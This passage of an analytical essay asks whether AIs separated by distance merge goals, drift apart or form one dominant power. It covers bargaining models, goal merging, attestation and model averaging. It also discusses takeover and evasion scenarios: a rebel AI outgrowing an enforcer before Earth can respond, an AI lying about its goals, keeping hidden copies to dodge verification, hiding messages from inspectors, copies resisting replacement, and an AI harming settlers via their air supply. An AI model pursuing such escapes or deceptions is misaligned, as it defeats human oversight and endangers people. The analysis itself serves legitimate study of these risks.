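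Old information doesn't always hurt. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents worked on one shared piece of text, and in 499 runs one of them stopped reading updates after the fifth step. The work was corrupted 29.1% of the time in those runs, compared with 40.6% when all four stayed up to date. Agents with the same fresh information all tried to fix the same step, while the out-of-date agent worked on something else. The paper calls this a degenerate case, because a sensible design wouldn't have four agents writing in the same place.

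### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which language-model agents with a shared goal do the same work at several realistic distances. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could divide eight agents between two simulated sites and delay each message between the sites by a tenth of a second, 1.3 seconds or 12 minutes, to represent the distance to the other side of the Earth, the Moon or Mars. They could limit the link's bandwidth separately to distinguish its effects from those of delay. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions NetEm, a tool that reproduces delay and message loss on real network traffic. For Mars, a simulation could skip the time when every agent is waiting, so that a test wouldn't take weeks.

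To test whether late news leads to bad decisions, the task would have to change while messages were in transit, as in a simulated supply network with new orders and canal closures. Writing a Python function is the same task however long an agent waits, so delay would make the team slower without making its answer worse. *Async-RBench* (2026) has part of what is needed. It tests how nine models handle results from helper agents when those results are late, out of date or contradictory, and compares agents that receive each result as it comes with agents that wait for all of them.

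The experiment would also need many runs because teams vary so much: about 200 for each delay to reliably detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%. Some teams should have time to agree on a plan before the delay begins, since theory suggests that planning ahead can replace many messages. If teams with a good plan did almost as well at Mars distances as in one building, distance would matter less than the agents' ability to plan. If teams failed about equally often at every distance, as those that couldn't agree on rounding might, better agents would help more than faster links.

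## Can distant AIs merge their goals, and does the merger last?

Slow or badly written messages considerably hinder coordination even among agents that share a goal. AIs that belong to rival companies or governments also have conflicting goals. Some writers expect such AIs to resolve this conflict by goal merging, in which two or more AIs bind themselves to pursue one jointly agreed goal. If this worked over long distances, AIs on different continents or planets could act as a single power while remaining separate minds.

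### Why merging might cost less than trading

In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a bigger company has more managers and employees who pursue their own interests.

Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it all their information and property. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal. Wei Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves might all adopt the combined goal instead, with a trusted third party to check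 that they had. That process could stop at two large groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they might have no use for ours. This weakens a hope of the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected advanced robots to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws we do. The post also raises a problem for AI safety. If humans can shut down or change one AI but not another, the two may be unable to merge, and the controllable AI could lose out to rivals that can merge.

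### Bargaining over the weight

Let A and B be the utility functions of two AIs, one on Earth and one on Mars. The merged AI maximises

U = wA + (1 − w)B,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two sides have to agree on.

Suppose an AI on Earth and an AI on Mars control 100 factories between them, and each AI's utility is the square root of the number of factories working for its goal, so each extra factory matters less than the one before. If they fight, they destroy 20 factories and the winner takes the other 80. Earth has a 60% chance of winning, so its expected utility from fighting is 0.6 × √80, or 5.37, the same as having about 29 factories for certain. Mars has a 40% chance, which makes fighting worth the same to it as having about 13 factories for certain.

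If the merged AI assigns a factories to Earth's goal and b to Mars's, U is highest when

a/b = (w/(1 − w))².

| w | Factories for Earth's goal | Factories for Mars's goal | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 29 | 71 | The least Earth would accept |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | An equal split |
| 0.55 | 59 | 41 | Nash's solution |
| 0.72 | 87 | 13 | The least Mars would accept |

Both sides prefer any weight between 0.39 and 0.72 to a fight, so they still have to agree on one. John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal outcome, which gives Earth 59 factories and Mars 41. A rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, which leads to almost exactly the same split here.

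Both rules depend on what happens without a deal. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargaining between very unequal powers, points out that this is clear if the two sides can only exchange simple, safe goods, because each keeps what it has. It's much less clear when they can threaten each other. If Earth builds weapons that raise its chance of winning from 60% to 80%, Nash's solution gives it 77 factories instead of 59. The prospect of a merger may therefore encourage both sides to build weapons before they negotiate.

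The square root also makes the example easier than some real cases would be. If each AI valued every factory equally, the merged AI would give all 100 factories to Earth if w were above one half and to Mars if w were below it. At exactly one half, it would be indifferent. The two sides could toss a weighted coin to choose the merged AI's goal. Both would prefer that to a fight, because a coin toss destroys no factories, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

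### Objections to cheap merging

Commenters on the 2019 post disagreed about whether bargaining or enforcement is the main obstacle, but the case for enforcement is stronger. Suppose one country would win a war against another with 90% probability, and the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the stronger country winning on nine of the ten sides. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise its overall chance of winning to 99%. The weaker country would therefore refuse to roll, although both would prefer the die to a war if the result were binding. AIs are in the same position until they can bind themselves to their agreements.

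Another objection is that an AI may have no explicit utility function to average. An AI agent's goals depend partly on its instructions and surroundings, so no file contains them. Defenders of merging reply that two AIs could find the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of the judgements. They add that AIs whose goals were easy to separate out could merge and outcompete the rest. Nobody seems to have shown how to extract a present-day model's overall goals in this way, so the reply is still speculative.

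An AI could also lie about its goals to get a better deal. It could claim that a small share would make it furious, then rewrite itself before the merger to make the claim true. The other side would then need to know what the AI originally wanted, perhaps from records of its training, and would have to trust those records. A cheating AI may also be harder to punish than a person, because software can copy itself and hide.

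Agents can be combined in ways other than a weighted average. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and measures its welfare with a logarithmic score. It proves that averaging the probabilities can never make every member strictly better off, and that no method can if there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, multiplying weighted probabilities instead of adding them can benefit everyone. This suggests that the method of combination matters as well as the weights, though the proof concerns an abstract measure of welfare and not control of factories.

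These objections make a sudden, complete merger less likely, at least early on. AIs may start with ordinary contracts that either side can leave, and gradually get better at coordinating.

### What happens when the two sides expect different things

Even if two AIs can merge, a fixed w may be a bad deal for both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved this for parties that disagree about the facts. It looked for Pareto optimal policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

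In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

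0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this arrangement, which is effectively a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out, because it will either split every cake or favour the same person whatever the colour. The example also shows a flaw in the suggestion in Wei Dai's 2008 post that a merged AI should average the parties' beliefs and, separately, their utility functions. With equal weights, such a robot would assign red and green equal probability, split the cake every time and leave both parties with 20.

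Critch showed that an efficient merged AI has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also has to change the weights as it learns. After it has made observations o, the weights are in the ratio

w · P_A(o) : (1 − w) · P_B(o),

where P_A(o) is the probability that A's beliefs gave to those observations, considering what the merged AI had done. Whoever predicted better gains weight.

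A Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what A expects for A and what B expects for B. The proof uses the fact that a single agent would maximise the same sum if it thought a hidden coin had decided everything in advance: with probability w, the world works as A believes and A's goal is the right one, and otherwise B's beliefs and goal are the right ones. As this agent observed the world, it would update its estimate of how the coin had landed, so the weights change exactly as probabilities do. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present the rule as a generalisation of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which parties with the same beliefs have fixed weights. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining, describes the parties as betting weight on the AI's next observation.

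The stakes can become very large. Suppose Earth and Mars merge with equal weights and agree to divide the 100 factories after a year. Earth thinks that dust storms will stop work on Mars in 20% of weeks, and Mars thinks 10%. The year has 5 stormy weeks out of 52. The ratio of Mars's weight to Earth's is then

(0.1/0.2)⁵ × (0.9/0.8)⁴⁷ ≈ 7.9.

The factories are split according to the square of this ratio, so Mars's goal gets 98 and Earth's gets 2. Earth accepted these terms because it expected about ten stormy weeks, which would have moved the weights about 7 to 1 in its favour.

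An arrangement may not survive if one side loses nearly everything over a small disagreement about the weather. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Earth and Mars could limit how far the weights can move. Both would expect a little less at the start, but the loser would have less reason to revolt.

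Critch lists other gaps in the theory. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't ensure that both parties do better than they would without a deal. The theorem also gives neither party a reason to report its beliefs and goals honestly.

### Why separated AIs are likely to disagree

AIs in different places see different events, and news from elsewhere reaches them late. If they keep learning, they also come to interpret the same news differently. AIs from different developers may have disagreed from the start.

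Critch's rule applies only to disagreement that remains after the parties have learned each other's beliefs and taken them into account. If the AI on Mars has watched dust storms for ten years and the AI on Earth hasn't, the AI on Earth should learn from the other's estimate instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that one side might give up some weight in return for the other's evidence, but he leaves the procedure for future work.

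More bandwidth therefore makes a merger safer. If the two sides can share most of their evidence before they agree on terms, they have less left to bet on. They may still disagree because their training led them to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and the rule was made for this kind of disagreement. Two copies of one model should have little such disagreement at first, but they would also have less need to merge.

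### What a merger needs from the link

Most of the data sent in a merger is one large file, the new AI's model. The table uses an assumed size of one terabyte for this file and compares a good link on Earth with a radio link from another planet.

| What the sides send | Size | At 100 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms of the merger | 40 kilobytes | 3 microseconds | 0.03 seconds |
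| The merged AI's model | 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 9.3 days |

Sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The signal's journey from Mars adds at most 22 minutes, or less than 0.2%. Ten times the bandwidth would save more than eight days. Negotiation needs more round trips, but twenty offers and replies at a typical distance to Mars would take a little over eight hours, still much less than the transfer.

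Handing over property takes longer if neither side wants to go first. The two sides could transfer control of 1% of their assets at a time and wait for confirmation after each step, so that a cheat could never gain much more than 1%. A hundred steps would take 20 seconds between opposite sides of the Earth and about 42 hours between Earth and Mars, which would still be worth it to end a conflict between the planets.

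### Why it is hard to prove what a distant machine runs

Receiving an AI's code doesn't prove that the sender is running it. In an example from *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on trust between AIs, an AI writes a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates, then shows you the program and claims it is its own source code. You cooperate, but the AI is running different code and cheats you.

Wei Dai proposed that both sides watch the new AI being built. That is easiest if the merged AI will run in one place. But an AI that controls factories on two planets needs a copy on each because of the delays already described, and each side then needs inspectors at the other's site. If Earth sends its inspector to Mars as software, the inspector will run on Martian hardware, and Mars could tamper with it. Earth would have to ship equipment that it trusts, which takes months with present rockets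 and could be the slowest part of the merger.

Remote attestation avoids some of this travel. It works in five steps:

1. A manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The distant party sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key.
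5. The distant party checks the signature against the certificate. The random number shows that the answer is new.

Some current processors, including chips for AI, can do this. The answer shows that a chip holding a certain key measured a certain file. It doesn't show how the software will behave, so both sides must still understand the model they have agreed to run. It also covers only the moment of measurement. An answer from Mars is at least three minutes old when it arrives, and the owner may have changed the software since then, unless the hardware prevents that.

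Attestation is weakest against someone who owns the machine and can open it. In 2025, security researchers used cheap equipment to tap the memory of servers with protected Intel processors and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, the owner can forge attestations for any software. A distant rival has physical control of its own machines, so it could try the same attack. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that AIs could combine protected chips with audits of the factories that make them and mathematical proofs about the chips' designs, but this approach is untested.

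Cryptographic proofs depend less on hardware. They can show that a particular answer came from running a particular model on a particular input, without revealing the model's weights. zkLLM's developers reported in 2024 that their system took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, so a link of 10 megabits per second could carry it in less than a fifth of a second. Distance is therefore no obstacle, but producing proofs is far too slow to cover everything a large AI does, so the two sides could reserve them for a few important decisions.

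Neither method can prove that Mars, while running the merged AI exactly as agreed, hasn't also kept its old AI on a hidden machine, waiting for a chance to take back control. To rule that out, Earth would have to find or account for every machine that could run the old AI. Some checks for hidden machines measure reply times, because a machine that sends a question elsewhere for help takes longer to reply. On a long link, the delay can vary by a few milliseconds, which can be enough to hide that extra time.

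### How the merged AI's copies come apart

If the merger succeeds, copies of one AI with one goal run in both places. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that this is a great advantage over human organisations. Copies with the same values can ask each other for private information and expect an honest answer, which people with different interests often can't do. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that copies would still know different things, and that explaining a large, complicated plan to all of them might take a lot of effort. By the end of the exchange, he was more convinced that conflicts of interest cause the larger losses in companies. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

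If each copy applies Critch's rule to what it sees locally, their weights w in the merged goal will differ until each receives the other's observations. Suppose the copy on Earth comes to value progress on goal A twice as much as progress on goal B, and the copy on Mars does the opposite. Earth's copy will give up 1.5 units of B to gain one unit of A, and Mars's copy will give up 1.5 units of A to gain one unit of B. Together, these trades leave each goal half a unit worse off. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues for the same reason that everyone who cooperates should maximise the same weighted sum. The copies could avoid the loss by changing the weights only on fixed dates, using only records that both have had time to receive.

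Learning creates deeper differences, because if each copy keeps training on its own experience, its goals may change along with its weights. A copy that spends years keeping a Martian settlement alive may learn to put the settlement first, even if nobody intended it to. This change, called value drift, could reverse the merger without anyone deciding to break the agreement.

### When diverged models can be recombined

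The cheapest way to reunite two diverged models is to average their weights, as sites already do at intervals during some distributed training. It works only if the corresponding parts of both networks still do the same job. A tiny network shows how it can fail. Take

f(x) = max(0, px) + max(0, qx),

where p and q are its weights. One copy has learned p = 1 and q = −1, and the other has learned p = −1 and q = 1. Both compute the same function, the size of x without its sign. But the average has p = 0 and q = 0, so it always outputs 0. Averaging two perfect networks has produced a useless one, because each had given its two units the opposite jobs.

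To find out whether two larger networks have this problem, researchers test the mixtures between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α going from 0 to 1.

Two networks have "linear mode connectivity" if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied image-recognition networks at different stages of training, then trained both copies on the same data in different orders. When they copied a larger network at the start of training, the error usually rose sharply between the two trained copies. When they copied it after a short period of shared training, the error stayed low. The shared training had apparently settled which parts of the network would do what.

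Copies of a fully trained model share much more training before they diverge. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues further trained many copies of one image model with different settings, then averaged the weights of those that worked well together. This "model soup", as they called it, was often more accurate than the best single copy. Companies now use related methods for language models. In 2025, for example, Cohere trained separate specialist versions of its Command A model and merged them.

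Averaging still dilutes what each copy has learned. If two copies learn unrelated things, their average contains only half of each change. If n copies make changes of equal length in unrelated directions, the average change is only 1/√n as long as each one, which fits the shrinkage Google's researchers saw in decoupled training. Engineers can add the changes instead of averaging them, but conflicting lessons may then interfere with each other.

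So averaging is most likely to work for copies that share a long history, have been apart for a short time and have learned compatible things. It is likely to fail for models that two developers trained from different random starts, although reordering the units before averaging can fix this in the tiny network and helps with some larger ones. Simple averaging can't work if the networks have different structures. Nobody can yet say in general how many months models can learn separately before averaging stops working.

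These experiments also measure accuracy and error, not goals. If one copy has come to favour Earth and the other Mars, the averaged model might treat both planets fairly, favour one, or behave in a way neither copy would. An AI that merged its copies by averaging would need to test its goals again after each merge.

When averaging fails, the sites can send experience instead of weights. A link of 10 megabits per second carries about 39 terabytes a year, or roughly 10 trillion tokens of text. That is ten times the amount used to train INTELLECT-1, and enough for a new model to learn from much of what happened on both planets. This method takes far more computation than averaging, but the networks don't need to match. A harder problem is that a copy whose goals have drifted may resist being replaced. The sites therefore have to merge the copies while the copies still agree to it, and a slow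 link means a longer wait between attempts. Errors could also build up over many generations of copying.

### Coordinating without messages

Copies of an AI can make some joint decisions without exchanging messages. They can follow a plan made before they separated, or they can independently work out the same new plan. Two copies that run the same program on the same data get the same answer if their hardware rounds numbers the same way and they use the same random numbers.

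AIs on Earth and Mars could make joint decisions from a shared record. Each would send the other a timestamped copy of everything relevant it observed. If the link worked, both would have every observation more than about 22 minutes old. They could then run the same program on only those observations and act on the result at the same moment, without discussing the decision. However, a lost message could leave them with different records.

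AIs that aren't copies can sometimes predict each other too. *AI cooperation in practice* describes programs that read each other's code and search for a mathematical proof that both will make the same choice. If a program finds one, it cooperates. This avoids the endless loop that would occur if each program tried to simulate the other. A technique from mathematical logic lets both programs find such a proof in a limited number of steps, even if they are written differently. But each program must have the code that the other really runs, so the AIs still need a way to verify it. If either AI has learned something since they exchanged code, the proof may not apply to the program it now runs.

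Similar AIs might cooperate even without reading each other's code, by treating their own choices as evidence of each other's. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, and Oesterheld develops the idea. Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other agent will make the same choice as you with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because your choice doesn't cause the other agent's. Even for those who accept it, the case for cooperating weakens as the agents learn different things, because p falls.

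Small prediction errors also add up. If each copy correctly predicts the other 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting 100 predictions in a row right.

When the copies have different information, even perfect knowledge of each other's programs doesn't guarantee that they will act together. Suppose copies on Earth and Mars have agreed to switch off their satellites together if a severe solar storm begins. Each site's sensors detect a real storm 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. Both sites will switch off in 81% of storms, but in 18% only one of them will. Each copy knows what the other would do with any reading, but not what the other's sensors have read. If the satellites can survive for 22 minutes, the copies could wait that long and decide from the shared record. Otherwise each copy has to act on its own sensors' readings.

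## Does distance make many AIs more likely than one, on Earth and in the solar system?

Copies on Earth and Mars that act on their own sensors are making decisions without each other, and some people think that this is how one AI would turn into many. The argument has four steps:

1. Messages arrive late, so an AI spread over several places has to let each place make some decisions alone.
2. Places that decide alone have different experiences and learn different things.
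3. After enough different experiences, they have different goals.
4. Places with different goals become independent powers.

Each step of the argument needs a further premise, and only some of those premises follow from distance. If every step held, no single AI could rule the solar system for long, and perhaps none could rule the Earth.

### Where each step needs a further premise

Delay forces some decisions to be made locally, as with the Mars rovers, though far fewer on Earth. But whoever makes a local decision may not have the final say. A bank manager who can approve loans of up to $50,000 still works for the bank, which sets the limit, audits the loans and can dismiss the manager. Local decisions lead towards independence only if the centre gives up powers like these.

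Whether AIs that make decisions locally also have different experiences depends more on bandwidth than on delay. Suppose a settlement on Mars sends Earth everything its AI observes. After ten years, Earth's copy of the record lacks at most the last 22 minutes, or about 0.0004% of it, and this gap does not grow. Now suppose the settlement's cameras and instruments produce 50 gigabits per second, but the link carries only 10 megabits per second. The AI on Mars has to choose what to send, because Earth can receive only one bit in every 5,000, and the amount Earth has missed grows every day. An operator can reduce this gap by paying for a better link.

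Whether different experiences lead to different goals depends on how an AI stores its goals. If they are stored separately from its knowledge, ten years on Mars will change what it knows without changing its goals. If they are spread among many habits and rules of thumb, as people's seem to be, new experiences can change them. Even then, operators can keep the model's weights fixed and let the AI at each site learn only by adding to its records. This should slow changes in its goals, though it may learn less well than an AI that keeps training.

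An AI that keeps training can drift even if it stays in one place. Distance makes drift harder to correct because the sites can't compare themselves as often. How much this matters depends on how fast the AIs think. At 600 times human speed, roughly the pace of the fastest chips today, a signal's typical round trip to Mars takes the equivalent of ten days of human experience. If two sites drift apart over years of experience, ten days between comparisons is no problem. At a million times human speed, the same round trip takes the equivalent of nearly 48 years, and the sites could drift far apart before either heard from the other.

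The largest gap in the argument is the last step, from different goals to independent powers. People in different regions of a country often want different things without forming separate countries. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that its subjects might hardly notice it from day to day. AIs on Mars could have their own goals under such a singleton without being its rivals.

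AIs on Mars could rival those on Earth only if they could refuse Earth's demands, which would require their own energy, spare parts, chip factories and defences. If they imported all their processors from Earth, a blockade would eventually shut them down. Distance encourages independence in this case, because a settlement months away by ship has much more reason to make its own supplies than a data centre in Singapore, which can get replacement parts by air the next day.

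### Can parts that know different things be one agent?

Another version of the argument infers separate identities almost directly from differences in knowledge. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, an essay drafted in 2021, starts from the claim that any very capable AI has to keep learning because the world keeps changing. Some of what it needs to learn is available only in particular places, and moving data takes time and energy, so the essay predicts that a large system will develop regional centres that process and compress data before passing it on. Different parts of the system would then know different things at any moment, and the essay predicts that this would turn them into separate individuals.

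The link between knowledge and identity comes from an idea in biology. Food or poison that enters one part of a body soon affects the rest, so even selfish parts would have good reason to cooperate. Parts that are less affected by what happens to each other have less reason to do so. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, and two loosely connected parts might share weather forecasts but not security plans.

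The essay illustrates this with an AI that sends part of itself on a mission to a distant region of the universe. While the part is away, the main system changes in important ways. When the part returns, each may suspect the other of plotting, and both may be reluctant to share sensitive information. The example raises the question of whether they are still one system.

The essay says that its argument is not enough to establish its conclusion, and that a distributed system good at reorganising itself might be so closely connected that "singleton" would be a fair name for it. But it argues that people underestimate how quickly differences in information could lead to differences in goals.

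The returning part has reason to distrust the main system only if the goals of either could have changed during the mission. Not knowing what the other has learned isn't enough. A submarine crew may spend two months knowing very little of what their navy has learned, but they still come home and hand over their logs. Two places can also share the same fortunes without fast messages. If Earth and Mars depended on each other's exports, a disaster on one planet would hurt the other within months.

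On the opposing view, the parts can know different things and still be one agent, like the layered minds described earlier. A computer on Earth and another on Mars might make separate plans for the next minute but work out a single plan for the next decade by exchanging half-finished calculations instead of sentences.

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, also leans towards unity, arguing that it may be useful to regard many cooperating copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one AGI. An AGI is an AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Chimpanzees lost control of their future to humanity as a whole, whose members had learned from each other over many generations. No single clever human could have done that to them. But Ngo expects a collective to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AI of equal ability, because its members may have different goals.

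In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, and offers two tests to make the question clearer. The first is whether either program has a reason to outwit the other, for example by acting at random so that the other can't predict it. The second is whether both sides would keep pursuing goals if somebody cut every cable between them. The computers on Earth and Mars are two agents by the second test, but one by the first as long as neither gains by deceiving the other. The first test is the better guide to whether they are rivals, and distance and late news are not enough to give either computer a reason to outwit the other.

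### Could a central power enforce unity across the delay?

Even if some AI on Mars did want independence, a central power might be able to stop it. Suppose the rebel doubles its strength every D, and the response comes after a delay L. Before the response arrives, the rebel's strength grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If D is one day and L is 45 minutes, slightly more than a signal's longest round trip to Mars, the factor is 2^0.031, or about 1.02, so the rebel gains only about 2%.

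If the rebel starts with a thousandth of the enforcer's strength, it needs about ten doublings to catch up. It can do that before the response only if each doubling takes less than a tenth of L.

| Round trip | Growth if strength doubles daily | Growth if strength doubles hourly | Doubling time needed to catch a force 1,000 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth, 0.2 seconds | Under 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.02 seconds |
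| Earth to Moon, 2.6 seconds | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.26 seconds |
| Earth to Mars, 45 minutes | 2% | 68% | 4.5 minutes |
| Earth to Neptune, 8 hours | 26% | 256-fold | 48 minutes |

Software can double its number of copies every four and a half minutes, though nobody knows how to build factories that multiply that fast. In 2003, the Slammer worm doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds at first, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. A similar worm on Mars could run out of machines to infect before Earth received the first report of it, and by then it might control the whole settlement.

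The model leaves out the time needed to notice the rebel. If strength doubles daily and nobody notices for ten days, the rebel grows about 1,000-fold, and the 45 minutes adds only 2%. The rebel could be hard to notice from Earth. Ngo suggests that AIs might be easier to understand if the channel between them carried less data, but Hobson replies that well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decompress them. An inspector on Earth would also see only the small part of the settlement's data that the link could carry.

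The model also leaves out travel time. A radio order works only if something on Mars will carry it out. If Earth has to send ships, they take about seven months to arrive with present rockets. In that time, a rebel that doubled its strength every week would become a billion times stronger, if it had enough energy and materials.

Some attacks don't need any growth. An AI that already runs the settlement's air supply could kill everyone there before Earth could intervene. Earth could punish it later, and the threat of punishment might deter it.

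A central power can avoid most of these delays by putting an enforcer on Mars in advance. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its owners would store copies of its weights in several places, so that losing one would not destroy it, and could reload the original as a check. A copy on Mars could respond to a rebellion within seconds, without first contacting Earth.

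Animal bodies deal with cancer in a similar way. A damaged cell often destroys itself, and nearby immune cells kill many of those that don't. Neither process needs instructions from the brain. Cancer still occurs, and a local enforcer could also fail. A rebel might capture it, or its constitution might not cover an unforeseen situation. Its goals might also drift, although keeping its weights fixed would reduce that danger.

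Delay within the solar system won't do much to prevent a singleton if people can build an enforcer they can trust. Without such an enforcer, one AI may fail to control its own copies even inside a single data centre. Delay matters most when an enforcer usually works but sometimes needs correcting from outside.

Enforcement may not need a central authority. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat anyone else. Once enough agents follow it, the rest have a selfish reason to join. An agent on Mars could cheat traders on Earth for up to 22 minutes before they heard about it, but it would gain little from that delay if it hoped to trade with them for years.

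### How much does a head start matter?

So far, the central power has been in place before the rebel appears. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely one AI is to reach that position. In their basic model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's. The time each AI takes to become powerful cancels out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

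Measured in days, a lag of about 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3 make a single winner almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance is about 0.3%. (Both examples allow for a few days of uncertainty in each number.)

This model has no term for distance, but it is easy to add one:

attack time + transit time < lag + defence time.

A cyberattack takes only as long to arrive as a message. In a very close race, the leader might have a 50% chance of winning, with the same uncertainty as in the second example. A transit time of 22 minutes would lower that chance to about 49.9%, and a tenth of a second would make no noticeable difference. If the leader has to send ships, even the 60-day lead is too short, because the attack would arrive after about 216 days and the rival's defence would be ready by day 63.

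An AI on Mars is much safer from a leader on Earth if it has disconnected its important systems from the network. The same precaution would help an AI on Earth less, because weapons could reach it within an hour.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the conditions for a single winner are fairly likely to be met. Research on computer security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. With more investment, defenders may find nearly all the weaknesses and gain the advantage.

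Additional rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader has an 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of defeating them all. It must also divide its resources among the attacks. If no AI can be sure it is ahead, each has a stronger reason to defend itself, because another may already be planning an attack.

The model assumes that the AIs can't make a deal, because the leader could accept a payment and attack anyway. Binding agreements would change the result, but they could lead either to lasting peace among several AIs or to a merger.

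### Self-improvement and coalitions

A head start matters more if the leader can use it to improve itself quickly. Suppose each new generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the one that designed it, and the leader is three months ahead. If a generation takes three months, the leader stays 1.5 times as capable as its nearest rival. If a generation takes a week, the leader stays nearly 200 times as capable. But if each generation improves less than the last, the rival gradually catches up.

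Evidence about these returns is indirect. Language models need larger and larger increases in computation for each equal reduction in error, which suggests diminishing returns. However, better training methods can offset this, and nobody has measured the returns when AIs do most of the research. Power stations and chip factories also take months or years to build, which should slow even a very intelligent leader.

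Distance has little effect on any of this. A signal's round trip across the Earth adds a fifth of a second to work that takes days or months. If an AI did improve itself in rapid steps that needed every site, delay would give it a reason to gather its hardware in one place, which wouldn't create new rivals.

A leader can also grow without improving its design, because its resources help it acquire more. Players of strategy games such as *Civilization* call this snowballing. It works well against computer opponents, but human opponents notice it and combine against the leader. Suppose five powers have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15. The largest can defeat any one of the others, but the other four have a combined strength of 70. If they notice the danger in time and trust each other enough, they can hold the leader back for as long as it stays weaker than the four combined.

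Distance could make a single winner more likely by slowing communication within a coalition of AIs that opposes the leader. The coalition's members might be scattered across the solar system, while the leader had most of its hardware in one place and could act without waiting. Distant kingdoms found it harder to unite against an empire before it conquered them one at a time because, unlike players in a game, they couldn't talk instantly. A 22-minute message delay would hardly matter in a war fought with ships, but a cyberattack might defeat several coalition members before the rest had heard about it.

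Many AIs might also survive without any distance between them. Ocean plankton live in water that currents constantly mix, and they compete for the same light and nutrients, yet a great many species coexist. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in eating or infecting it. Rivals could similarly specialise in exploiting a dominant AI if it had a lasting weakness. An AI far ahead of its rivals might not have one, so the comparison fits better when the AIs are closely matched.

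The order of events could matter more than any of these delays. Missions to settle Mars have to launch from Earth, so an AI that controlled all the launches could fill the rest of the solar system with its own copies, even if it had never defeated its rivals on Earth. If several powers settled Mars separately, a central power that arose later would have to overcome them from months away. Long travel times would help preserve whichever arrangement came first.

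### Does cheaper communication favour one AI or many?

Even if distance favours many AIs, better communication doesn't necessarily favour one. The economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, published in 1937, shows why. Coase argued that companies employ people instead of buying everything they need on the market because buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract. Managing employees has costs too, so a company grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as paying somebody else to do it.

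The same reasoning applies to AIs. One large AI has to keep all its parts informed and working towards the same goal, while separate AIs have to find each other, negotiate and check each other's work. Both arrangements need messages, so both become easier when messages take less time or bandwidth.

Let c be the cost of a message. Suppose a task needs p messages if separate AIs trade, and q messages if one AI does everything. The other costs, mainly checking and supervision, are a for trade and b for one AI. One AI is cheaper if

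b + qc < a + pc.

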